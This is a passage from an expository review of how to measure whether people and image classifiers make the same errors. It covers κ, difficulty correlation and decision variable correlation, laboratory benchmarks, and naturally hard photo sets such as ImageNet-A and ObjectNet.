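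Finally, the researchers correlated the model's pattern of difficulty with people's and corrected the result for noise. To estimate the noise, they split each observer's responses into two random halves and correlated the halves, which gave a measure of reliability. They then divided the correlation between model and people by the square root of the product of the model's reliability and people's reliability. For example, if the raw correlation is 0.40, the human reliability is 0.64 and the model is perfectly reliable, the corrected value is 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.50. A model that exactly reproduced people's pattern of difficulty would be expected to score 1, even with noisy data.

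The networks of the time predicted which objects people confused, but all of them fell significantly short of predicting people's errors on individual images. Confusion matrices alone would therefore have made the networks look much more human than they were. The object's size, position, pose and contrast did not explain the failures, and changing how the networks were trained did not remove them.

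Difficulty correlation can be high even when a model is much less accurate than people, if the same images are hardest for both. It requires many responses to each image and a graded output from the model, and it treats all the volunteers as one "archetypal" person. Geirhos and colleagues object to this pooling, and their results show that it matters. CORnet-S did well on the measure that Rajalingham and colleagues developed, but its κ with individual people was close to zero.

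Other primates give some sense of the scale. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports that, image by image, macaques correlated with people at 0.77 and marmosets at 0.73. Two sets of human data, collected in somewhat different experiments, correlated with each other at 0.90.

### Comparing decisions inside the brain and the network

Some measures compare systems' internal activity instead of their answers. The best known check whether pairs of images that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. They need recordings from both systems, and they can be influenced by features that neither system uses for the task. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* found that networks with similar internal activity also tended to make similar errors. It had no internal data from people, so it is unclear whether this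 also holds between people and machines.

Decision variable correlation is meant to keep only the activity that matters for the task. Signal detection theory describes a choice between two answers as a reading on an internal scale, where the observer says "dog" above some threshold and "cat" below it. Qian and colleagues estimate that reading from recorded activity. For each pair of categories, they find the weighted combination of neurons or network units that best separates the two, which gives every image a position on the scale. They then correlate two observers' positions within each category, correct for noise and average the results.

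Qian and colleagues applied this to recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images, and to 43 networks trained on ImageNet. They also computed κ on the same data, using a simple classifier to turn the recorded activity into answers.

| Pair | Decision variable correlation | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey and monkey | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Network and monkey | 0.29 | 0.13 |

By either measure, the networks agreed with the monkeys 50% to 60% as much as the monkeys agreed with each other. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet had lower decision variable correlations with the monkeys.

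These numbers need some caution because they come from only two monkeys, which looked at the pictures without doing any task. The researchers therefore had to infer the monkeys' "decisions". The images' raw pixels also correlated with the two monkeys, at 0.15 and 0.20, which suggests that part of the networks' 0.29 could come from simple features such as an object's outline.

Qian and colleagues also argue that earlier studies found such low κs between people and networks partly because the networks were less accurate. They reanalysed the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues had used and found that κ was low wherever accuracies were far apart. The criticism is fair, but unequal accuracy explains only part of the gap. In the silhouette example, removing the mismatch factor raises the score from 0.19 to 0.25, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the 0.49 average for pairs of people.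 The monkey data also suggest that unequal accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because the shortfall remained even though the researchers could read the right category quite accurately from both brains and networks.

They also question the high κs between networks. To turn 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories, Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the classes in each category. Qian and colleagues found that this made the networks choose some categories far too often on line drawings. Since the networks shared this bias, they made many of the same errors. When Qian and colleagues trained a new classifier on each network's internal activity, accuracy rose and the networks agreed less with one another.

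Whether this counts as a correction depends on the research question. The new classifiers had learned from labelled line drawings and the original networks had not, so they were not quite the same systems. Shared biases also cause shared mistakes. If two networks both answer "bird" whenever they are unsure, one is a poor check on the other, even if their internal activity is very different. Decision variable correlation is designed to ignore such biases, so it is better suited to studying how systems represent images than how they fail.

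### Choosing a measure

| To find out whether two observers... | Use | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| miss the same items | κ | Right or wrong for each item, from both |
| give the same wrong answers | Misclassification agreement | Full answers to the same items, with many shared errors |
| confuse the same categories | Class-level error divergence | Confusion matrices, which may come from different images |
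| find the same images hard | Difficulty correlation | Many responses to each image, and graded model outputs |
| represent a choice in the same way | Decision variable correlation | Recordings of internal activity |

For an ordinary experiment with ten volunteers and a few hundred images, κ is the sensible starting point, because the other measures need more responses or a different kind of data. Misclassification agreement requires no extra data if the experiment recorded full answers, and it is worth reporting when both observers got at least several dozen of the same items wrong. Difficulty correlation is better when hundreds of people each see only a few images, since any two of them will have too few images in common for a useful κ.

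Anyone who publishes a κ should also give both accuracies and a confidence interval. Readers can use the accuracies to work out the highest κ the pair could have reached and the share of answers that copying would have to explain. If the maximum is 0.2, a κ of 0.15 is close to the most agreement possible. If the maximum is 0.9 and pairs of people score 0.5, a κ of 0.15 shows a real difference from those pairs, provided that its confidence interval stays well below 0.5.

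## Running the laboratory comparison

Much of the research on how people and image classifiers err uses a single experimental design. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, developed it, and Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used it to collect the human answers that later went into the first study of error consistency. A trial takes about two seconds:

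1. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to show the volunteer where to look.
2. The image appears for 200 milliseconds.
3. A patch of random noise, called a mask, replaces it for another 200 milliseconds.
4. A grid of 16 icons appears, and the volunteer has 1.5 seconds to click on one.

The papers give conflicting viewing times. The original design and the later benchmark use 200 milliseconds. The 2020 study of error consistency also gives 200, but the researchers who collected its data reported 300.

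Five of the categories are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). All 16 are at the level of detail people naturally use; most of us would say a picture shows a dog rather than a German shepherd. Volunteers have to choose one category, even if they are guessing, because a classifier always gives an answer. Each category appears equally often, in shuffled order.

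The short exposure is meant to make people process images a little more like the networks do. Standard convolutional networks pass information only from the pixels towards the answer, while the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. People can recognise an object in a glance of under 200 milliseconds, probably without much help from this feedback. The mask then gives the visual system something new to process. This can't eliminate feedback, and Geirhos and colleagues say only that the mask reduces it as far as psychophysical methods allow.

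### From 1,000 labels to 16

A network trained on ImageNet still produces a probability for each of its 1,000 labels. Researchers use WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, to find the labels that belong to each category. The categories cover 227 labels in total, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

The original design added up the probabilities within each category, which favours categories with many labels. Later studies average them instead. Suppose a network assigns a total probability of 0.6 to 100 dog labels and 0.2 to two elephant labels. The sum favours "dog", but the average favours "elephant", at 0.1 per label against 0.006. Averaging corrects for a mismatch between training and the experiment. If all labels are equally common in training, the network is trained on fifty times as many dogs as elephants, which biases its probabilities towards dogs, whereas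 the experiment shows equal numbers of each.

Averaging also has a drawback. When a network is unsure, a category with few labels can get the highest average because of just one of them. This may partly explain why Qian and colleagues found that averaging made networks choose some categories far too often on line drawings. The alternative is to train a new final layer with 16 outputs. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this for their 2021 benchmark because every choice made during the extra training could affect the errors they wanted to measure.

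### Few people, many trials

For the benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues tested volunteers in a darkened room, 107 centimetres from a calibrated screen. Each volunteer first took an eye test and completed 320 practice trials on undistorted images, with a beep after every mistake. Volunteers received €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

Testing in the laboratory let the researchers control timing, viewing distance and attention. They would have lost that control by testing thousands of people online, though it would have been easier. Long sessions with a few people also suit κ, because every pair of volunteers saw hundreds of the same images. But four volunteers make only six pairs, so the human–human level depends heavily on who took part.

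### Why clean photographs are not enough

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people and networks are both about 96% accurate, so each makes about six errors in 160 images. If two observers each miss six photographs and share no errors, κ is −0.04. One shared error raises it to 0.13, and two raise it to 0.31. A difference of one image can therefore make a network seem to have quite a lot in common with people or nothing at all. Adding photographs helps only slowly, because observers answer about 24 of every 25 correctly.

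Clean photographs also make it hard to see differences in strategy. A cat usually has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so an observer who relies on either will be right. Researchers can separate the two cues by altering the image, but their results then describe how people and networks handle altered images.

### The position in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues used three sets of altered images in 2020, with answers from ten people. All three sets began as the same 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds:

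- For silhouettes, the researchers filled in each object's outline with black.
- For edge drawings, they used a standard edge detector to turn each photograph into lines.
- For cue-conflict images, they used software to repaint an object in the texture of something else, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. This gave 1,280 images.

The experimenters kept only photographs that four well-known networks all classified correctly, so when one of those networks fails on a silhouette, the alteration must be responsible. But this selection also removed any objects that were hard for the networks to classify even before the photographs were altered.

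The 2020 study compared the ten people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and with the recurrent network CORnet-S. On cue-conflict images, people had an average κ of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.068 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with CORnet-S. The two networks had a κ of 0.711 with each other. AlexNet, a much simpler network from 2012, had a slightly higher κ with people than either, at 0.080. The highest κ between any person and CORnet-S was lower than the lowest κ between any two people.

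Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies. However, their accuracies limited how high κ could go. This table shows the highest possible κ for an average person and an average network, calculated from the published accuracies.

| | Cue conflict | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average accuracy | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
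| Networks' average accuracy | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Highest possible κ | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Variation in κ explained by ImageNet accuracy | 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |

(The paper's text puts the networks' average accuracy on silhouettes at 0.54, but the individual accuracies it lists average 0.45.)

On edge drawings, the networks were so much less accurate than people that κ had to be close to zero. Those scores therefore provide almost no evidence about shared errors. On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's κ of 0.068 is more than half the maximum possible. Its copied share, which allows for the mismatch in accuracy, is about 0.13. That is 40% of the human–human level, compared with 20% for κ. The copied share was also limited, to at most 0.23, because the network got so few images right.

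The observers' answers are better evidence for different strategies on these images. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the object's shape, although the volunteers' instructions said there were no right or wrong answers. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%, as Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2018. ResNet-50's low accuracy on this set is therefore a sign that it relied on different information from people. The error consistency of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S is also solid evidence, because both were right on 18% of the images and nothing forced their score up or down.

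The results were more encouraging on silhouettes, the fairest test of the three. Networks more accurate on ImageNet agreed more with people about which silhouettes were hard. Part of this trend comes from higher accuracy on the silhouettes themselves. AlexNet identified 43% of them and ResNet-152 identified 56%, and that difference alone would raise κ by about 14% if the copied share stayed the same.

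On clean photographs, by contrast, more accurate networks agreed less with people. This is weak evidence, because only two people classified those photographs and there were so few errors.

The 2020 results describe the networks of that time, and newer models have since scored higher on some of these sets.

### The model-vs-human benchmark

The 2021 benchmark extended the comparison to 17 sets of images, with 85,120 trials from 90 people.

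| Images | People | Trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 7 | 800 |
| Photographs repainted in the style of a painting | 5 | 800 |
| Edge drawings | 10 | 160 |
| Silhouettes | 10 | 160 |
| Cue-conflict images | 10 | 1,280 |
| Twelve sets of distorted photographs | 4 per set | 1,120 or 1,280 |

The twelve distortions come from the original 2018 design. Two change the colours, one to greyscale and the other to false colours. Others reduce the contrast, add random noise to every pixel, or rotate the picture. Low-pass filtering blurs the picture, and high-pass filtering keeps only its fine detail. Two more treat a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Phase noise shifts the patterns by random amounts, and power equalisation gives every picture the same mix of strong and weak patterns. The last three use the Eidolon toolbox to displace small parts of the picture.

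Geirhos and colleagues could reuse the 2018 images but not the 2018 answers, because each volunteer had seen different images. So they collected new answers, showing the same images in each set to four people.

Most of the graded distortions have eight strengths, so 1,280 trials give 160 images per strength. A κ between one network and one person at one strength is about as uncertain as in the silhouette example, where the interval ran from 0.06 to 0.33. Averaging over people, strengths and sets makes the final score much steadier, but a surprising result at a single strength could easily be due to chance.

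The researchers chose image sets that would be unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet. These images may be more familiar to models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably contained few cue-conflict images but more greyscale and low-contrast ones.

### Setting the distortion by human difficulty

The strengths of different distortions are in different units, so there is no obvious way to match a level of blur with a level of contrast. Xu and colleagues put them on one scale by measuring how much each condition reduces people's accuracy. They used 14 of the benchmark's 17 sets:

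1. Convert each person's accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%.
2. Average the converted accuracies for a distorted condition, and subtract the average for undistorted images.
3. Divide by the standard deviation for undistorted images.

Undistorted images averaged 2.14, equivalent to about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that reduced people's accuracy to 75% would score about −3.7, and one that reduced it to 50% would score −7.6. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that sorted the conditions into four ranges, from nearly undistorted to unrecognisable.

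In the easiest range, models were usually more accurate than people, and there were too few errors to say much about agreement. With mild distortion, people agreed with one another about equally well for every type of distortion. For high-pass filtering and reduced contrast, κ between people rose slightly as accuracy fell, which suggests that people began to fail on the same images. With strong distortion, agreement between people varied more by type. People were close to guessing in the hardest range, which Xu and colleagues left out when they ranked the models.

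They ranked 31 models by averaging κ and misclassification agreement with people, then dividing by the human–human value for the same condition. With mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers. With strong distortion, vision-language models and transformers were about equally close to people, and closer than convolutional networks. The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but the abstract matches the results. No model came near the human–human level overall.

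Convolutional networks had a κ near zero with people on strongly blurred images, but this result needs careful interpretation because the networks also recognised few of these images. Matching conditions by human accuracy does not match the models' accuracy, and a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can be. If people are right on 50% of the images and a network on 15%, κ cannot exceed 0.30.

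The comparison also can't separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training, because most of the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections of pictures and text. The researchers counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as one of their nine transformers, though one model is unlikely to have changed the ranking.

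### Is the comparison fair?

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) suggests three ways to tell differences in underlying competence from differences in performance. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurred vision, or give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Where neither works, they should adapt the task separately for people and machines. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

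The laboratory design already places some of a network's limits on people, who get one brief look and a fixed list of answers. The human–human consistency level also allows for accidental errors, such as those caused by a blink. If anything, this favours the network, because blinks affect only one of the two observers in a human–machine pair.

Experience is harder to equalise. Volunteers got no feedback during the experiment, so they could not learn from their mistakes on the distorted images. But they had seen drawings, and objects through rain and fog, throughout their lives, while most of the early networks had seen only ImageNet photographs. A low κ may therefore reflect the network's training data rather than how it works.

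The choice of images can also create a difference between people and machines. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 0.71 on average, while the machines' fell by only 0.14 on the same crops. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. Funke, Borowski and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), but chose the crops according to a network's performance. The network's probability for the correct answer then fell by 0.99, so it was as sensitive to small crops as people were, but to different ones.

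That solution can't be used for error consistency, because κ requires both observers to answer the same items. Researchers can only report how they chose the images and check whether the result holds for images chosen another way.

Funke and colleagues propose five checks for any such comparison:

1. Isolate the property under study. People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a low κ alone cannot show which difference caused it.
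2. Align the conditions, and state any differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary. A network may succeed without using the method people use.
4. Test whether the finding generalises to other tasks and images.
5. Resist human bias, including the assumption that a task requires the strategy a person would use.

One of their experiments shows why the last three are needed. They trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline, and it was 99.95% accurate. People, who had to pick which of two drawings contained the closed outline, were right 88% of the time. The network's high score didn't show that it had learned what "closed" means, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines. A second network, which could use only small patches of the picture,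 still reached nearly 90%, partly by detecting the loose end of a short line.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance on this task, although people need only a few examples. Funke and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on 28,000 images, and it reached high accuracy. Firestone mentions an earlier version of their work in a footnote but calls the method inefficient. With only 1,000 images, same–different problems were harder for ResNet-50 than spatial ones. Funke and colleagues reply that this comparison is also unfair, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task. ResNet-50's high accuracy with the larger set rules out the claim that these networks cannot learn the task, but it is still unclear whether they learn it less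 efficiently than a person with the same experience would.

Critics can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. Measuring people on the same images protects well against this, since the volunteers missed a quarter of the silhouettes. The choice of people still matters. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score, despite having a human brain.

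## Testing with naturally hard photographs

Photo search engines and warehouse robots usually work on unaltered photographs, and laboratory results may not carry over to them. Distortions can exaggerate the difference between people and machines, because a network trained on ordinary photographs has had no training on images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Distortions can also hide differences. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, point out that the model-vs-human benchmark mostly changes the local texture of a picture and leaves its overall structure alone. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well people and networks recognise an object seen from an odd angle.

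Ordinary photographs are so easy that people and networks make hardly any errors to compare. Researchers have therefore collected naturally hard images, which are unedited photographs that people or models often misclassify. They have to decide whether the images should be hard for people or for models, and that choice can determine the result in advance.

### How selection can decide the result

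Suppose a person and a model each misclassify 200 of 1,000 photographs, and 100 of those errors fall on the same photographs. A researcher who wants a harder test could keep different parts of the set:

| Photographs kept | Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0.375 |
| The 200 that the model missed | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| The 200 that the person missed | 0% | 50% | 0 |
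| The 300 that at least one of them missed | 33% | 33% | −0.5 |

Neither the person's answers nor the model's change from row to row. In the second row, the person seems far better than the model, and the two share no more errors than expected by chance. In the third row, the model seems far better. The last row discards all 700 photographs that both got right, which turns a fair amount of agreement into systematic disagreement, even though the selection looks even-handed.

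A second model that was not used in the selection also does worse on the selected photographs if its errors resemble the first model's. Funke and colleagues ran into the same problem with cropped pictures, where the sensitivity they measured depended on whether people or a network had guided the cropping.

### ImageNet-A: photographs that one network got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known set of naturally hard images, ImageNet-A. The title borrows a term for inputs that somebody has altered to fool a model, but these photographs are unaltered. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

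1. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, relying on the labels that users had given them.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They deleted the picture if a network got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 pictures of any one confusion, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far too common.
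4. They chose by hand from what was left, keeping pictures that were clear and showed only one of the classes.

The researchers started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, for example. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those. The finished set has 7,500 photographs.

The second step favours pictures that a network gets wrong, and the fourth favours pictures that people get right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classified about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, but pictures that the students could not recognise were unlikely to be included. The set is a good source of pictures that people recognise and ResNet-50 does not. It cannot show how common such pictures are, or whether there are as many that ResNet-50 recognises and people do not.

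A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A pictures correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. Error consistency (κ) is useless when accuracies are this far apart, because if people are right on 90% of the pictures and a network on 2.17%, κ cannot exceed 0.005.

The scores of other networks are more informative, since nobody had selected the pictures to make them fail. If their errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, they should have scored near their usual 90%. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, scored about 2%, and two vision transformers scored 19.0% and 28.2%. This supports the fourth reading of "alien", that machines share errors that people do not make, at least for the networks of that period. Ten times as much training data raised ResNet-50's score only to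 11.41%.

Some of the errors were strange as well as common. In a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, classifiers labelled it a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Other errors had an obvious cause once the researchers looked for it. For instance, networks mistook hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels.

Newer models have surpassed those scores. *IronViT* (2026) tested several current vision-language models on ImageNet-A by giving them the class names, with no further training on ImageNet. PE-Core-L/14 did best, with 90.24% right, about the same as the graduate students. SigLIP 2 got 85.56%. PE-Core-L/14 belongs to a family that Meta introduced in *Perception Encoder* (2025), which reported an average of 86.6% over a group of ImageNet robustness tests.

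When people and the model are equally accurate, researchers can test whether they miss the same pictures. At 90% accuracy, each would make about 750 errors on the full set, and about 75 of those errors would fall on the same pictures by chance. A researcher could detect a much smaller excess over chance than in any experiment with 160 silhouettes. The choice of pictures would still affect the result, because a model that had inherited some of ResNet-50's weaknesses would look less human on ImageNet-A than on a random sample of photographs.

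### ObjectNet: photographs posed at random

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to remove the regularities of photographs that people choose to share online, such as upright chairs and teapots on tables. A network can exploit these regularities without learning much about the objects themselves. The team did not use a model's failures to select the photographs.

The researchers recruited workers online to photograph household objects at home. An app offered each worker ten kinds of object, with rarer kinds offered more often, and the worker picked one they had. The app then randomly assigned one of four rooms, a rotation for the object and one of three camera angles. An outline on the phone's screen showed the required position. For almost all classes, workers saw no example pictures, so that they would not look for similar objects. The workers, 5,982 in all, took 95,824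 photographs. The researchers kept 50,000 photographs covering 313 classes. They told the people checking the photographs to be permissive, since a strict check would have removed the ones that are hard for people.

Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, were tested on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Background, rotation and viewpoint each changed accuracy by about 15 to 20 points between the best and worst settings. Training on ObjectNet pictures helped little. ResNet-152's accuracy rose from 29% to 39% after training on eight pictures per class, and to 50% after training on half of the set. Seven people got around 95% right in a preliminary test.

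Part of the gap came from the task. ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects, and a classifier that outputs "table" for a teapot on a table is marked wrong. The seven people had the easier task of saying which objects were present. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticised the original test for running classifiers on whole cluttered scenes. Testing them on the object alone raised accuracy by around 20–30%, but it was still at least 15% lower than on ImageNet.

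ObjectNet therefore gave stronger evidence than ImageNet-A that people handled unfamiliar views better than the networks of 2019 did, but it did not show whether people and networks failed on the same photographs. Barbu and colleagues found that the photographs people consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of an object or views that hid its shape. They wrote that it was unclear how human-like the networks' errors were.

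### Photographs that every network gets right or wrong

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) examined how errors were spread over ImageNet's existing 50,000 validation pictures. They first trained 13 variants of one small network, changing its design, its training settings or only the random numbers it started from. Every variant had a κ of around 0.7 with the original, and changing the design made hardly more difference than changing the random numbers.

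The 13 variants were about 69% accurate. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the pictures, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If all pictures had been equally hard and the variants had erred independently, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the pictures, and they would almost never all have been wrong.

Meding and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP. When they allowed one model to differ from the rest, 46.0% of the pictures were "trivial", 11.5% were "impossible" and 42.5% were in between. Most of the agreement between networks thus came from pictures on which almost any network would have given the same result.

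When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible pictures, κ between many pairs of models dropped to nearly zero. They concluded that the models really do differ and that the trivial and impossible pictures had masked the differences. This is plausible, but the drop is partly a result of the selection, because removing pictures on which nearly all models agree must lower the agreement between them. This is also why κ fell to −0.5 in the last row of the table above. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models than with two, and Meding and colleagues are right that any given pair could still have agreed on the remaining pictures. Even so, a κ near zero on those pictures is somewhat weaker evidence that two models differ than it would be on a random sample.

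They also tested whether people could tell the trivial pictures from the impossible ones. Volunteers with no background in machine learning saw one of each side by side and chose the one they thought a network would find easier. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72% to 89%. The volunteers also tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average κ of 0.59 between them.

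This counts against the third reading of "alien", on which people cannot foresee a machine's errors. The volunteers did well without training, but they had an easy version of the task, since each pair came from the two extremes and 42.5% of the pictures never appeared. Someone who supervises a single network must judge one picture at a time, including the many that some networks get right and others wrong. The volunteers also predicted only that networks would fail, not how. A person might guess that a half-submerged alligator would cause trouble without guessing that a network would label it "fox squirrel".

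In a second experiment, eight people described pictures of all three kinds, and their answers suggest what the volunteers may have noticed. The models' average accuracy was 64% on pictures with a clear main object and 37% on pictures without one. It was 61% for objects shown in a normal way and 34% for those shown very oddly. None of these features fully separated the impossible pictures from the rest.

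### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A picture with no clear main object may be hard to recognise, or it may just have a poor label. ImageNet records only one answer per photograph, so if a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, a network that names one of the other objects is marked wrong, though few people would call its answer a mistake. Other labels are plainly wrong, including those of about 6% of ImageNet's validation pictures, according to earlier work that Meding and colleagues cite.

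Bad labels make models look less accurate than they are. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested newer vision-language models on the original validation set, where they were 83–85% accurate, and on a cleaner one, where they were 91–93% accurate. Their error rate on the cleaner set was about half as high.

Less obviously, wrong labels can also inflate error consistency by adding shared errors that neither observer made. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "dog", a person and a model who both answer "wolf" are both marked wrong. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels and that both observers give the true answer to all of them. On the other 940, each makes 94 errors, which overlap only as often as expected by chance. The two observers then have a κ of 0.35, all of it due to the labels. This is higher than the κ of any of the 52 models on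 the model-vs-human benchmark.

Real tests are rarely this bad. Sorting pictures into 16 broad categories makes many label errors harmless, because a terrier labelled as the wrong breed still counts as a dog. ImageNet-A's makers memorised the 200 classes so they could reject any picture containing two of them, and left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee". Label errors also explain only a little of the agreement Meding and colleagues found. Most of the impossible pictures remained after the researchers set aside those with suspect labels.

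Researchers who have kept the full answers can easily check for this problem by inspecting the pictures on which people and models give the same answer but the label differs. Some will be real mistakes that the observers share, which are the most interesting items in the test. Researchers should relabel or drop the others before computing κ.

### Ordering photographs by viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, defined a picture's difficulty by how long people need to see it. The methods so far define it by what networks do, by how somebody posed the picture, or by a label that may be wrong. They cropped pictures of 50 kinds of household object from ImageNet and ObjectNet around the object, and showed each one for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a mask. Viewers then chose among 50 names, with no time limit. A picture's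 minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which at least half of the viewers named the object correctly.

The study collected 200,382 answers to 4,771 pictures from 2,647 people online. Each picture had 42 viewers, seven for each of six exposures, and no one saw the same picture twice. With only seven viewers per exposure, the value for a single picture is rough. If 60% of all people could recognise a picture at some exposure, there is about a 29% chance that fewer than half of seven random viewers would recognise it, making the picture seem harder than it is. Averages over hundreds of pictures are much more reliable.

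Most pictures were easy, and those that people recognise after a brief flash make up slightly under 90% of what a standard accuracy score measures. The hard ones tended to be atypical, poorly lit or partly hidden. People found ObjectNet about as hard as ImageNet, but networks find it much harder. The researchers had cropped the pictures, so clutter cannot explain the difference. Something about ObjectNet's odd angles and backgrounds made the pictures harder for networks but hardly affected people. This fits the second reading of "alien", that machines share fewer errors with people than people do with one another.

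Within each collection, though, most models were much less accurate on pictures that people needed longer to recognise. Mayo and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 learned these pictures later in training and reached its final answer in later layers, and that smaller alterations were enough to make it misclassify them. Together, these three measures correctly predicted which of three bands of human difficulty a picture belonged to 47.7% of the time, which is better than chance but leaves much unexplained.

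The pictures that slow people down are often the ones that networks get wrong. But with 10 seconds to look, twelve people tested in the laboratory were almost 100% accurate even on the hardest pictures, while the models' accuracy fell steeply. The exception was CLIP, whose gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet was closest to people's, on both hard and easy pictures.

This suggests that a supervisor deciding which of a network's answers to check can reasonably start with the pictures that make her hesitate. However, the results on ObjectNet indicate that networks may also fail on pictures she recognises at once.

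### Unusual poses and less time

If people need longer to recognize hard pictures, then with too little time they might make the same errors as a network. Ollikka and colleagues tested this with objects in unusual poses. They used computer renderings on a blank background instead of photographs, so they could rotate an object without changing anything else.

The researchers rendered 51 objects in 180 random rotations each and ran a version of Noisy Student on the images. From these they chose 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that the network got right and 45 rotated ones that it got wrong. Viewers had to choose between the correct name and a wrong answer based on the network's guesses, so random guessing would be right half the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve others for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask. All 24 then repeated the test with no time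 limit.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The last three rows show vision-language models from 2024. Gemini matched people who had unlimited time, so unusual poses no longer reliably distinguished the best models from people. Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did so well. It may have evaluated the two names in turn, as a person can, or its training data may have included more rotated objects, perhaps including the ones in this test, which were available online.

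The study also measures selection bias unusually directly. The five classifiers were not used to choose the pictures, but they were right on 80.0% of the rotated pictures that Noisy Student got right and 54.2% of those it got wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy was 18 percentage points lower on the pictures Noisy Student got wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 32 points lower. People did about equally well on both halves. Selecting pictures that one network got wrong therefore lowered most other models' accuracy but not people's. Selection doesn't explain the whole gap between people and models, because on the half that Noisy Student got right, people with unlimited time were nearly perfect and the best of the five classifiers scored 82%.

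At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the classifiers. This makes the comparison of errors much fairer than most, because no mismatch in accuracy lowers κ. The classifiers still had significantly higher κs with one another than with people. Ollikka and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind do not describe people in a hurry well.

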